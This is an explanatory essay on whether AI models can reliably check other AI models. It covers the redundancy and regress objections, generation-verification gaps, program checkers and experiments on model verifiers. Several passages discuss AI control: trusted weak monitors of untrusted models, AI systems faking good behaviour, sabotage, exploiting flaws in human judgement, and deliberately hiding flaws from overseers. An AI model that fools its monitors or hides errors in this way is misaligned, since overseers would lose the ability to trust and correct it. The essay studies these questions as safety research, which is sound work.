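# The verifier regress objection to using AI models to check AI models

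## The objection and its premises

The verifier regress objection is an argument against relying on one AI model to check the work of another. It holds that a model good enough to catch the errors could have done the work itself, while a model that isn't good enough needs to be checked by a further model, which raises the same question again. The objection matters because many proposals for making AI systems reliable or safe use a second model to check the first.

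In May 2026 Jarred Sumner had Anthropic's model Claude translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. According to his account for Bun, one copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, and two other copies looked for reasons it would fail. The reviewing copies saw only the changed lines and none of the writer's reasoning. At one point the new code passed a block of memory to a library that would close it a moment later, then released the block immediately. The library would have kept using the released memory and then released it a second time. The code compiled, but a reviewing copy found the fault, and a one-line change fixed it.

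If the reviewing copy is the same model that wrote the line, why did it not write the line correctly in the first place? Nwaneri (2026), in *Claude Code Wrote the PR. Here's What the Code Review Actually Caught*, described a similar case, in which the review tool Qodo found six bugs in code from Claude, and a reader asked much the same question. Nwaneri answered that the model continues with whatever is plausible when it writes, but looks for where the plausible code fails when it reviews. This explanation fits what happened at Bun, but it is a guess about the mechanism without experimental support.

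The generator is the model that produces the answer, plan, proof, code or action. The checker is whatever gives a verdict on that output, whether or not it is a model. In Sumner's project, the compiler and a test suite with a million assertions were checkers too. Ground truth is the correct verdict, and something other than the models under test has to determine it. For the memory bug, ground truth was how the compiled program would behave on a real machine, regardless of what either copy of Claude concluded.

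There are five main kinds of proposal for using models as checkers. Developers can train a reward model, usually on human judgements of which output is better, and use its scores to train a generator or choose among its answers. In self-consistency, they ask one model the same question many times and keep the most common answer. In critique, a second model, or a second copy of the first, looks for flaws in an output and reports them, as the reviewers did for Bun. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, normally a weaker model or a person. Finally, developers who suspect that a capable model may be working against them can monitor it with a weaker model they trust, which reads its actions and flags the suspicious ones.

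### The redundancy objection

The claim that a good checker makes the generator superfluous rests on three premises.

1. A checker is worth having only if it catches the generator's errors.
2. Catching an error takes knowing what a correct output would be.
3. Whatever knows what a correct output would be could have produced it, at no greater cost.

A useful checker therefore makes the generator redundant. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise.

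The word "catches" in Premise 1 can mean catching all of the errors or only some of them. The premise sounds obviously true, but much of the objection's force comes from switching between these two meanings. A checker that catches a third of the bugs may be useful even if it can't write the program.

Everyday experience supports Premise 2, since the surest way to check a long multiplication is to do it again. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) acknowledges that detecting some false claims takes essentially the same expertise as producing the right answer. Others can be detected with less expertise because they break the rules of syntax or arithmetic or contradict the evidence they cite. For example, a passenger can tell that a timetable is wrong if it shows a train arriving before it departs, even without knowing when the train runs.

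Premise 3 depends on its last four words. Somebody who can tell when a combination lock has opened could also open it by trying every combination, and the only obstacle is the time it takes. The generation-verification gap is the amount by which checking is easier, cheaper or more accurate than producing. There is evidence that this gap exists for language models. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models were right more often when judging the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems than when producing those steps. Less formal evidence comes from Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, which reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems that the model had failed to flag but identified immediately when asked about them.

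Researchers know the objection chiefly through a question in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), where Huang, Chen and colleagues asked why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the correct answer at its first attempt. They found that some earlier reports of successful self-correction had used the true answers to tell the model when to stop revising. They remarked that there seems little reason to use a model when the true answers are already available, which is the redundancy objection in the extreme case where the checker is an answer key.

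*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) addressed the same question and argued that a model sometimes answers wrongly even when it has the correct knowledge, so its first attempt can fall short of what it could do. If so, premise 3 is too strong, because a model that knows the answer may not produce it on the first try. Experiments would have to show whether having the model review its answer closes that gap.

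### The regress objection

The claim that checking by models never establishes trust has premises of its own, and none of them mentions how hard the work is.

4. A verdict deserves trust only if something has checked its source.
5. The source is a model, and so is whatever checks it.

The chain of checks therefore never ends, or it ends in something that nobody has checked.

This worry is much older than language models. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, collected statements of it from mathematics and computer science. Calude and co-authors observed that anyone who checks a proof may make a mistake, so another agent has to check the checker, and so on until no agents are left, and all of them could have been wrong. Fetzer raised the same problem about programs that verify other programs. Yampolskiy added that the chain typically ends with a single human, whose internal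 workings nobody can verify with present technology.

He also conceded that further checks raise the probability that a proof is correct, though they never make it certain. If "trust" in premise 4 means certainty, the conclusion follows, and it applies equally to every proof that human mathematicians have accepted. If "trust" means a high probability of being right, an unchecked final verifier with a long record of being right might be enough.

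The other reply to the objection is to deny that every checker in the chain is a model. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook (2025) asked who checks a formal proof written by an AI. His answer was proof assistants such as Lean, which are ordinary programs that reject any proof containing an invalid step. He then asked who checks the proof assistants, which raises the question of where checking can reasonably stop.

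Premise 5 has force because models resemble one another. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls another model's answer "external but not independent", on the ground that the same mechanism produces both models' errors. If the generator makes a mistake and the checker misses it for the same reason, the checker's approval adds no information. Yin's classification of checking methods includes this as a rule about what may count as ground truth. One would have to measure how often two particular models err together, and the rate may differ between pairs.

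### Strong checkers and weak ones

The two objections combine into a dilemma. If the checker is strong, meaning roughly as able as the generator, it could have done the work itself, and the generator is redundant. If the checker is weak, it misses errors, so its approval is worth little without a further check, and the regress begins.

The problem on the strong side is worse when the concern is safety. Transformer quotes Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, on the plan to have AI systems do the work of making AI safe. He argues that systems capable enough to help would also be in a position to disempower humanity, so a good part of the problem must be solved before anyone can use them safely. The problem on the weak side can arise even without a hostile model. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that research agents with no intention of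 sabotage would still leave systematic, undetected errors in their work, because many safety research tasks have no clear criteria and people judge them badly.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states the dilemma mathematically. If an overseer can express less than the system it audits, some change to the system can break the safety rule without the overseer detecting it. If the overseer can express as much, it is itself a general system and falls under Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Adding a second overseer to check the first raises the same problem. The regress therefore arises here when the overseer is strong, whereas in everyday versions of the objection it arises when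 the overseer is weak. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that debate and two related schemes for supervising strong systems are each a compromise between the two options, and that none of them escapes the dilemma.

The theorems exclude less than this suggests. They concern certificates that are valid for any program, or that survive any change a system makes to itself. A checker that catches most of the errors in one particular program is consistent with them, and Gumbau Mezquita allows that a fixed system can be verifiable at a given moment. The proof about towers of overseers also assumes that every overseer rewrites itself, which a model with frozen weights does not do. Any ordinary programming language meets the "as expressive" condition, so a small checker can be as expressive as its generator and still be unable to do the generator's job. This version of the strong horn therefore does not show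 that the generator is redundant.

Answering one objection can leave the other unanswered. Lean can check proofs that it could never have found, which answers the redundancy objection for formal proofs, but one can still ask who checked Lean. An answer key ends the regress because it is the ground truth, but it also makes the generator redundant.

### The objection at its strongest

When the redundancy objection is about doing the work, it has an easy reply, because many things are easier to check than to do. That reply does not answer the version in *Godzilla Strategies* (Wentworth, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong whose title compares using one AI to restrain another with asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. Wentworth argues that people use an AI overseer because they cannot see the relevant problems without it, so nobody else will notice if the overseer fails. When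 one AI helps to build the next, any better method of detecting misalignment in the new system is one that the developers would already have used on the old one.

In the comments, Wentworth says the same of interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The argument is that tools good enough to make the overseer dependable would work about as well on the original system, so the overseer adds little. In this version of the objection, premise 3 becomes the claim that whatever makes the checker trustworthy could have made the generator trustworthy with no more effort. Showing that a task is easy to check does not answer this version. A defender has to explain why the checker is easier to trust than the generator, perhaps because it is smaller or has a narrower job.

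Several readers objected that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts, such as error-correcting codes that recover data from failing disks. The reply in the thread was that those codes rest on a well-understood theory and alignment has no comparable one. Another reader pointed out that extra safeguards lower the chance of everything failing at once, as long as the failures do not coincide perfectly. Wentworth replied that this holds only if no safeguard raises the chance of failure. Both seem to be right, which makes the dispute an empirical one about how often the checker and generator fail together and what failures the checker itself introduces.

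The regress also has a hard version, which concerns chains of verifiers proposed on purpose. A question posted on the same forum, *Daisy chaining epsilon step verifiers*, suggests a series of systems in which the nth has intelligence H + n·e, where H is the human level and e is a small step, and each system verifies only the next one up. No checker is then much weaker than what it checks, but the risk of failure accumulates along the chain. If each of a hundred links has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. A commenter under Wentworth's post answered a similar point by proposing many interlocking chains, so that the loss of a single link is survivable, but this again depends on the links not failing for a common reason.

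Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, attacked the first link. Commenting under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, he mocked the idea as people of IQ 60 controlling people of IQ 80, who control people of IQ 100, and so on. He argued that machine learning can turn the ability to verify solutions into a generator of solutions, but that where people cannot tell good answers from bad, it produces a generator that exploits the flaws in their judgement. For example, if the judges of an essay contest always give the prize to the most reassuring entry, a model trained on their verdicts will learn to write reassuring essays.

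The post's author replied that the chain depends on trust, not control. He argued that the humans at the start could not restrain the systems at the end, but would not need to if each system was sound and took care that its successor was too. He accepted that stopping the early systems from faking good behaviour is most of the problem. This concedes most of the regress objection, because a chain of this kind can pass trust along, but somebody has to establish that trust at the start by other means.

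### Names, and what each proposal denies

The argument has no settled name. Gumbau Mezquita writes of the "verifier regress" and credits the idea to Yampolskiy, who called it an "infinite regress of verifiers". Yin uses "trust recursion" for a checker that tests a condition the model under test has declared, and Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, uses "measurement regress" when discussing panels of reviewer models. Cook uses Juvenal's line about guarding the guards. The redundancy objection usually appears as a question, without a name. With a few exceptions, people raise either objection in passing, in a line of an introduction or a forum comment, and seldom say which premise they have in mind.

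The five kinds of proposal part company with the objections at different places.

| Kind of proposal | Premise of the redundancy objection that it denies | Premise of the regress objection that it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | 3: recognising a good output can cost less than writing one | 5: the scores go back to human judgements |
| Self-consistency | 2: disagreement among answers points to an error even if nobody knows the right answer | None: every vote comes from the model in question |
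| Critique | 2: a flaw can show that an output is wrong without showing what would be right | 4: others can inspect the flaw for themselves, whoever found it |
| Debate | 3: a judge can follow an argument that it could not have constructed | 4: neither debater needs to be trustworthy, because each gains by exposing the other |
| Monitoring an untrusted model | 2: an action can look suspicious to a monitor that does not know the best action | 5: people vouch for the monitor, partly because it is weak |

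## Can something recognise a right answer it could not produce?

The redundancy objection depends on both premise 2, that catching an error requires knowing the correct output, and premise 3, that anything with that knowledge could have produced the output just as easily. Computer scientists have known counterexamples to both for decades, and recent experiments have found similar ones in language models.

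### Cost, accuracy and data

People who write about the generation-verification gap often don't say whether they mean a gap in the computation required, in accuracy or in training data.

A computational gap is the difference between the number of steps needed to produce a correct output and the number needed to check one. For many problems, a mathematician can work out this gap on paper.

A gap in accuracy is the difference between how often a model judges outputs correctly and how often it produces correct ones. A model that answers "yes" or "no" at random is right half the time, while a model that names a capital city at random is almost never right, so the raw percentages show a gap even when the model knows nothing. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, correct for this by subtracting the score a model would get by always giving the more common verdict. For example,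 if nine out of ten candidate answers are correct, a checker has to be right more than 90 percent of the time to count as useful. The choice of wrong candidates also matters because, as they point out, it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than to reject "London".

A gap in training data is the difference between the number of examples a model needs to learn to check a kind of answer and the number it needs to learn to produce it.

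One of these gaps can exist without the other. A model might judge proofs more accurately than it writes them, yet take longer to judge a proof than to write one. Premise 3 is about the resources that checking requires, so a gap in computation contradicts it most directly. A gap in accuracy contradicts it only if matching the checker's reliability would take the generator more resources than the checker uses.

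### P and NP

A finished Sudoku grid is correct if every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once, and the printed clues are still in place. Anyone who can read digits can check this by going through the 27 rows, columns and boxes, even if they have never solved a Sudoku. Solving one is harder. A puzzle with 30 clues leaves 51 empty cells, which can be filled in 9^51, or about 5 × 10^48, ways. Good solvers rule out nearly all of these by reasoning, but as grids get larger, the worst-case time for every known method grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

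Computer scientists call a problem "in P" if some program can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is in NP if some program can check a proposed solution within such a time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems that are not in P, but nobody has proved it. If P and NP were the same, every problem whose solutions are easy to check would also be fairly easy to solve, and premise 3 would be roughly right about all of them.

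Factoring is another example. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook imagines someone multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone else to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding it is practically impossible, and much of the internet's security depends on this. Here too, the belief that the problem is hard is based on experience, since nobody has proved that no fast method of factoring exists.

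With Sudoku and factoring, the answer contains everything needed to check it. For other problems, the generator can supply a witness, meaning extra material that makes the answer easier to check. Cook's examples include certificates that a large number is prime and certificates that a solution to an optimisation problem is the best possible. A large computer might find such a solution and a phone could then verify it. As Cook notes, short witnesses are harder to find for the claim that a problem has no solution, because one has to show that no solution was missed.

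### Checking a matrix product without computing it

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the multiplication of two square matrices, or tables of numbers. Suppose A and B each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and a program has returned C as their product. The schoolbook method computes each of the product's million entries as a sum of 1,000 smaller products, so it takes about a billion multiplications. Repeating this calculation would check C, but it would take another billion multiplications.

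Freivalds' check starts with a column r of 1,000 entries, each set to 0 or 1 by a coin toss. The checker multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the resulting column. It also multiplies C by r and compares the two results, A(Br) and Cr. Each of the three products takes about a million multiplications, so the whole check takes about 3 × 10^6. If C is the right product, the two columns always agree.

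If C is wrong, the two columns disagree with a probability of at least one half, so a single check misses the error at most half the time. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. Since C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. In row i, the two columns differ by d times the jth entry of r, plus terms that don't depend on that entry. With all the other coin tosses fixed, changing the jth entry from 0 to 1 changes this difference by d, so at most one of the two equally likely values can make it zero.

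If a table is wrong, the probability that twenty checks with fresh coin tosses all miss the error is at most 1/2^20, or about one in a million. The twenty checks take 6 × 10^7 multiplications, which is 6 percent of the number the schoolbook method needs. The probability bound holds for every wrong table, including one designed to pass the checks, as long as the designer can't predict the coin tosses.

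The check contradicts premise 2, since it can establish that C is wrong without computing any entry of the correct product. It also shows which row contains an error, because the two columns differ there. Computing the correct entries for that row would take another million multiplications.

Premise 3 fails here too, but only relative to known methods. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* pairs the check with Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices in about n^2.81 steps instead of n^3. For n = 1,000, this is somewhat under 3 × 10^8 steps, ignoring overheads, which is still far more than the check takes. Nobody has found a multiplication method nearly as fast as checking, or ruled one out. The lecture also gives a practical reason for having a checker, which is that programmers who want speed write complicated code that may have bugs. A short, simple checker can make such code safe to use.

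### Program checking

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, developed a general theory from examples of this kind. Their checker examines the answer a program gives on one particular input, rather than trying to prove the program correct on every input. It may run the program on other inputs as part of the check.

*Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) gives Manuel Blum's original definition of a checker. The user picks a confidence level k. If the program is right on all inputs, the checker must output CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k, and if the program is wrong on the input being checked, it must output BUGGY with at least the same probability. If the program is right on this input but wrong on some other, the checker may output either.

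As it stands, the definition allows a useless checker for every problem that a computer can solve, one that runs a correct program for the same task and compares the answers. The redundancy objection clearly applies here, because anyone who had the correct program would have no use for the one being checked. Blum and Kannan excluded such checkers by requiring that, as the inputs grow, the checker's running time become a vanishing fraction of the time that any correct program needs for the task. The time that the program under test takes to answer the checker's queries doesn't count. In *Spot-Checkers*, Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999) explain that a checker faster than every correct program for the task must be doing something other than running one. Any checker that satisfies Blum and Kannan's rule is a counterexample to premise 3.

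Kompella and Adleman's own checker is one example of "something different". It applies to the operation behind RSA encryption, which raises a number a to a power b and keeps the remainder after division by m. The checker relies on the rule that a^b times a^f equals a^(b+f). It picks f at random, has the program compute all three powers, multiplies the first two and compares the product with the third. If the program is right for most exponents but wrong for b, the product and the third power will usually differ. An earlier stage tests whether the program is right for most exponents, also by comparing its answers with one another. The program being checked does nearly all of the computation, and the checker detects errors from inconsistencies in its answers.

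The fastest known way to compute the power takes a number of multiplications proportional to log b, while the checker needs a number proportional to log log b. For an exponent of 2,048 binary digits, those two quantities are 2,048 and 11. However, Blum and Kannan's rule is about how the work grows, and the checker repeats its tests many times. At a miss rate of one in a million, the repetitions would take more work than computing the power directly for an exponent of that length. So a checker can meet the rule and still save no work at the sizes people use. Freivalds' check does save work at n = 1,000, so one has to calculate the saving for each case.

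A checker can save work by offering a weaker guarantee, as a test for sorted lists shows. Ergün and colleagues describe a test that picks a random entry from a supposedly sorted list and then looks for it by binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the list left to search. If the search doesn't arrive at the entry, the list is out of order. On a list of a million entries, each search takes about 20 comparisons. Three hundred searches, or about 6,000 comparisons, have a better than 95 percent chance of exposing any list that would need more than 1 percent of its entries deleted to leave the rest in order. Sorting the list takes around 20 million comparisons. However, a list with a single entry out of place will usually pass, so the test is useful only to someone who can tolerate a few misplaced entries.

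A sorting program could also return a correctly ordered list of the wrong numbers, which a checker that tested only the order would miss. UC Davis' *Lecture 11* deals with this by checking the contents separately. It turns the input numbers a₁, a₂ and so on into the polynomial (x − a₁)(x − a₂)…, does the same with the output numbers, and compares the two polynomials at random values of x.

### A perfect checker and unlimited time

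Premise 3 is true if time and computation are unlimited, as with the combination lock. When there are finitely many possible answers, a perfect checker can generate a right one by trying each in turn, without any other source of ideas.

Suppose that there are 10^20 candidates, only one of which is correct, and that a checker can test a million per second. Blind search would take about 1.6 million years on average. Suppose also that a generator takes one second per attempt and gives the correct answer once in 10,000 attempts. On its own it is of little use, because 9,999 in 10,000 of its answers are wrong. With the checker testing each answer, the expected wait for the correct one is 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. The search needs both the generator, which raises the chance of success per candidate by a factor of 10^16, and the checker, which makes up the remaining factor of 10^4 by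 rejecting wrong answers.

Even a tiny flaw in the checker makes blind search worse still. If the checker passes one wrong answer in a million, a search through all 10^20 candidates turns up about 10^14 wrong answers along with the right one. In 10,000 samples from the generator, about 0.01 wrong answers would pass on average, provided that the generator's mistakes are no harder to spot than random ones.

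*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves results about how many calls a method that combines a generator with a verifier must make to the generator, which writes a string one symbol at a time. In one of the paper's constructions, the task is to produce a string of D zeros and ones that contains an even number of ones and that the generator could have written. The generator's last symbol makes the number of ones odd unless the earlier symbols exactly match a secret string of length D − 1. Counting the ones in a finished string is trivial, but being able to do so gives almost no help in finding an acceptable string. Any method of finding one needs a number of calls that grows like 2^(D−1), which is more than 10^14 for D = 50.

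Their second construction uses a completely transparent generator, which produces every string with equal probability. The task is now to choose weights from a list so that they add up to a given total. Anyone can check a choice by adding up the weights, but finding a correct one is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for doing so would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

Finding a right answer can take far fewer calls when the checker can also judge unfinished answers. Botta and colleagues consider a generator that tosses a fair coin for each symbol and a task whose only acceptable output is a string of D zeros. If the checker sees only complete strings, the expected number of calls is 2^D × D, which for D = 50 is about 5.6 × 10^16. If it can tell after each symbol whether an acceptable ending still exists, the expected number is 2D, or 100.

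The redundancy objection is nearly correct for this second kind of checker. Someone who could ask it whether any partly filled Sudoku still had a solution could fill the 51 empty cells with at most 459 questions, by trying up to nine digits in each cell. But to judge unfinished answers perfectly, a checker has to know whether they can be completed. For hard problems, this is about as difficult as finding the solution, so premise 3 holds here.

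In practice, checkers of partial answers are imperfect, so much still depends on the generator. Botta and colleagues trained a checker to help the model CodeLlama write test cases for Python functions. Whenever the checker flagged the text so far as wrong, the procedure erased the last few symbols and continued from there. This produced more accurate and more varied test cases, with less computation, than the standard methods they compared it with.

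A checker can also help train a generator, by rewarding a model for answers that pass. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes as a law that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdicts closely match quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than just passed or failed. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to problems such as fitting eleven hexagons into the smallest possible larger one, scores them automatically and builds on the best.

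The law is a rule of thumb, since Wei gives no units for either side of the proportion. Some of his evidence is also weaker than it looks, because hard-to-verify tasks hardly appear in it. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved them so far, but he also says that benchmarks without the properties that make verification easy tend not to become popular. Factoring shows why his fifth property matters. A wrong guess at the factors of a 2,000-digit number gives no hint of how close it was, and a model that never guesses right never earns a reward to learn from. Wei claims only that AI will solve every easily verified task that is "possible to solve", and the claim depends heavily on that condition.

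He also points out that people can make answers easier to check by preparing in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases spares a programmer from reading the code line by line. Some tasks are about as hard to check as to do, and others can take longer to check. Fact-checking an essay, for example, can take longer than writing it.

### What language models can recognise

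None of this shows that a language model can judge answers it can't write. One might suspect that it can't, because the same network does the writing and the judging, and whatever it has learned about good answers should already be reflected in the ones it writes.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this suspicion where it is most plausible. Most reward models have an extra part that turns the network's internal state into a score. An implicit reward model has no such part. Its score for an answer y to a question x is

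β × ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model would write y, π₀(y|x) is the probability before training, and β is a fixed positive number. The score can rise only if the model becomes more likely to write the answer. It would be natural to conclude that such a model has to learn to produce right answers in order to recognise them.

Razin and colleagues proved that a model can rank every right answer above every wrong one and still almost never write a right answer. This is possible because the model's score for an answer depends on how much the answer's probability has changed, and the probability itself can stay tiny. Given a margin δ, they construct a model that scores every right answer above every wrong one by at least δ, while its total probability of writing a right answer has grown by a factor of at most e^(δ/β), where β is the constant that scales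 the score. If the model began with a 10^−20 chance of writing a right answer, and the margin corresponds to a factor of 1,000, its chance is still no more than 10^−17.

They then trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is NP-hard. Each training example described a network and gave two orderings of its points, one of which was a valid cycle. On networks it had not seen, the implicit reward model scored the valid cycle higher in 99.3 percent of pairs. A version with a separate scoring component did so in 98.0 percent. When the researchers had the implicit model generate cycles, it produced no valid ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

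The experiment shows that a model can gain the ability to recognise a valid tour without being able to write one, which premise 3 would not lead anyone to expect. The result is clean but narrow. Choosing between two tours, one of which is certainly valid, is easier than judging a single tour, and random guessing would get half of the pairs right. The labels came from researchers who already knew which tours were valid. Nobody trained the model to write tours, so the experiment doesn't show that a model of this size could never learn to.

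Finding tours is a computational problem. Davidson and colleagues distinguish computational gaps between recognising and producing an answer from factual gaps, such as recognising a name but not recalling it, and aesthetic gaps, such as admiring Shakespeare without being able to write like him. They describe the computational gap as provable for many problems, which is too strong a claim while it is unknown whether P equals NP. Their experiments are on facts, where blind search explains less of the gap because a fact either appeared in the model's training data or did not.

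Nobody can tell how often a model has seen a real fact, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten differently worded sentences for each. They trained a smaller and a larger model from each of four families on these sentences alone. At intervals they asked each model to name the cure, to say whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and to say whether a wrong candidate was the cure. None of these questions had appeared in the training.

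Every model went through a stage when it could judge candidate answers well above chance but could almost never produce the right answer itself. Further training usually closed the gap, although the smallest Phi-4 model kept one throughout. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed quickly, while the ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. This is probably because checking requires a choice between only two verdicts, whereas producing an answer requires choosing from everything the model could write.

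The researchers looked for the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which the web covers to different degrees. The models could neither answer questions about the most obscure items nor check answers to them. They could check answers about better-covered items but not produce them, and could do both for the best-covered items. The order matches the experiment with invented facts, but here the researchers had to infer how much the models had read about each item.

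After a model had learned an invented fact about a cure, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and trained the model further. When asked for the cure, the model now gave the new answer instead of the old one, but when asked to check each answer, it confirmed both. They call this a "multi-verse" state and trace it to the training sentences, none of which stated that the old answer had become false. They point out that real news seldom does so either. In this state, the model is better at producing the current answer than at checking answers, because it also approves the outdated one. A model that learns to recognise facts before it can produce them may therefore still be an unreliable checker once those facts change.

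Hard mathematics is closer to the work that people want checked. *Hard2Verify* uses 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, most of them requiring a proof. Three leading models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the solutions, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or depended on an earlier one. By this standard, 58 percent of the steps were right. The models were better at judging their own steps than at producing them, based on comparing, for each problem, the share of steps a model judged correctly with the share it had got right.

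A model can check steps more accurately than it solves them and still miss most errors. A checker that approves every step is correct whenever the step is right, so its score equals the solver's. To score higher, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. If 58 percent of steps are right, a checker that approves 99 percent of the right steps and 90 percent of the wrong ones scores about 62 percent, compared with the solver's 58.

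A more telling measure averages the share of right steps a model passed and the share of wrong steps it caught, so that a coin flip would score 50 percent. GPT-5 scored 86.5 percent across all three models' solutions. GPT-4.1, an older model, scored 56 percent, and its scores imply that it passed about 98 percent of the right steps but caught only about 14 percent of the wrong ones. The open model gpt-oss-120B did markedly better at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, so some of the accuracy depends on extra computation.

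A poor solver can still have some use as a checker. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were right throughout, yet it scored 78 percent on the same kind of average when it judged whole solutions by all three models. But the weakest checkers in the study approved almost everything, and the models' ranking as checkers roughly followed their ability to solve such problems. The researchers suggest that checking may require some ability to solve. The data can't settle this, since a generally stronger model would be better at both. If the researchers are right, a checker of hard proofs can be weaker than the generator, but only to a limited extent.

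## When checking is as hard as doing, or harder

Sudoku, factoring and matrix multiplication problems all have answers that are easier to check than to find, but people use them as examples because their answers are easy to check. John Wentworth made this complaint in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a LessWrong post about the lessons readers draw from P and NP. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so even if P and NP differ, nothing follows about problems whose solutions are hard to check.

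### Wentworth's argument and Christiano's replies

Wentworth's counterexample is about whether programs halt, meaning they finish instead of running forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since it can just print a word and stop, but deciding whether a given program halts can be extremely hard. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this correctly for every program.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that most people trust checking because of their experience with ordinary work. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He also thought the halting example proved little. Suppose a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that is 6.0000001 inches. Checking it would take precise instruments and a decision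 about what "tall" means, but the customer can just ask for a taller pile, since a twelve-inch one is easy to make. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops only if it finds one, and they can ask for a different program.

If the customer rejects every program that isn't plainly correct, they will also reject some that do halt. This matters little here, because plainly correct programs are easy to find, but it would matter a lot for a task whose best solutions are all hard to understand.

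Wentworth answered that borderline cases matter less than adversaries. Somebody who wants to deceive the customer will look for a program that seems clearly right but isn't, so the customer won't think to send it back. He added that everyday examples are a biased sample, because people tend to outsource work they can check. Reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If missing an error were punishable by death, he wrote, almost nobody would feel competent to review.

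Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either. This seems right, since the comparison is fair only if authors and reviewers face the same standard. He also said that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. He conceded that confirming that arbitrary code is secure is much harder than writing secure code, because an attacker can hide a weakness anywhere in the code and the defender has to check all of it. But once somebody has found a weakness, others can usually confirm it easily, and AI systems could find the weaknesses. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that remains hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out.

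Wentworth said that if such examples existed, he would expect not to notice them. Even if someone presented one, it would be hard to verify that it was a counterexample, so never having seen one is very weak evidence. He suggested looking at contests for obscure C code. He also took the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has exposed a real flaw in the other's case. Another reader objected that juries may go wrong because courts explain the criteria badly, or because jurors ignore them.

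In his last reply, Christiano pointed out that flaws vary in how hard they are to confirm, so people can look for ones that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred. Someone who can't explain a software vulnerability can also still prove it exists by attacking the system. He had looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code, and he thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

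In this final exchange, Christiano has the stronger argument about software, because his test doesn't rely on anyone noticing a perfectly hidden flaw. Wentworth's point still applies in subjects that have no equivalent of a successful attack. An example from mathematics fits both views. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map had a flaw that was hard to find, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood refuted it in 1890. The flaw was then easy to confirm, because Heawood gave a map on which Kempe's method fails and other mathematicians could follow the steps.

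### One instance or every instance

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "generation", which can mean answering a specific question, such as how to factor a given number, or producing any object with a certain property, such as a program that halts. A reader of Wentworth's post noted that his opening examples are of the first kind, while his counterexample is of the second.

If a question has a single right answer, checking can't be much harder than answering, because the checker can work out the answer and compare. When many different outputs would be right, checking can be harder than doing. For example, if the task is to write a program that halts, a reviewer who writes another one learns nothing about whether the original halts. A reviewer who is able to do the task can still discard the output and do the work, but then the generator was indeed redundant.

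Turing's theorem, like Rice's, rules out only a procedure that works for every program. If a program has no loops and never calls itself, a programmer can easily see that it will stop. Several readers made the same point about AI, where overseers only have to judge the plan or network in front of them, not every possible one.

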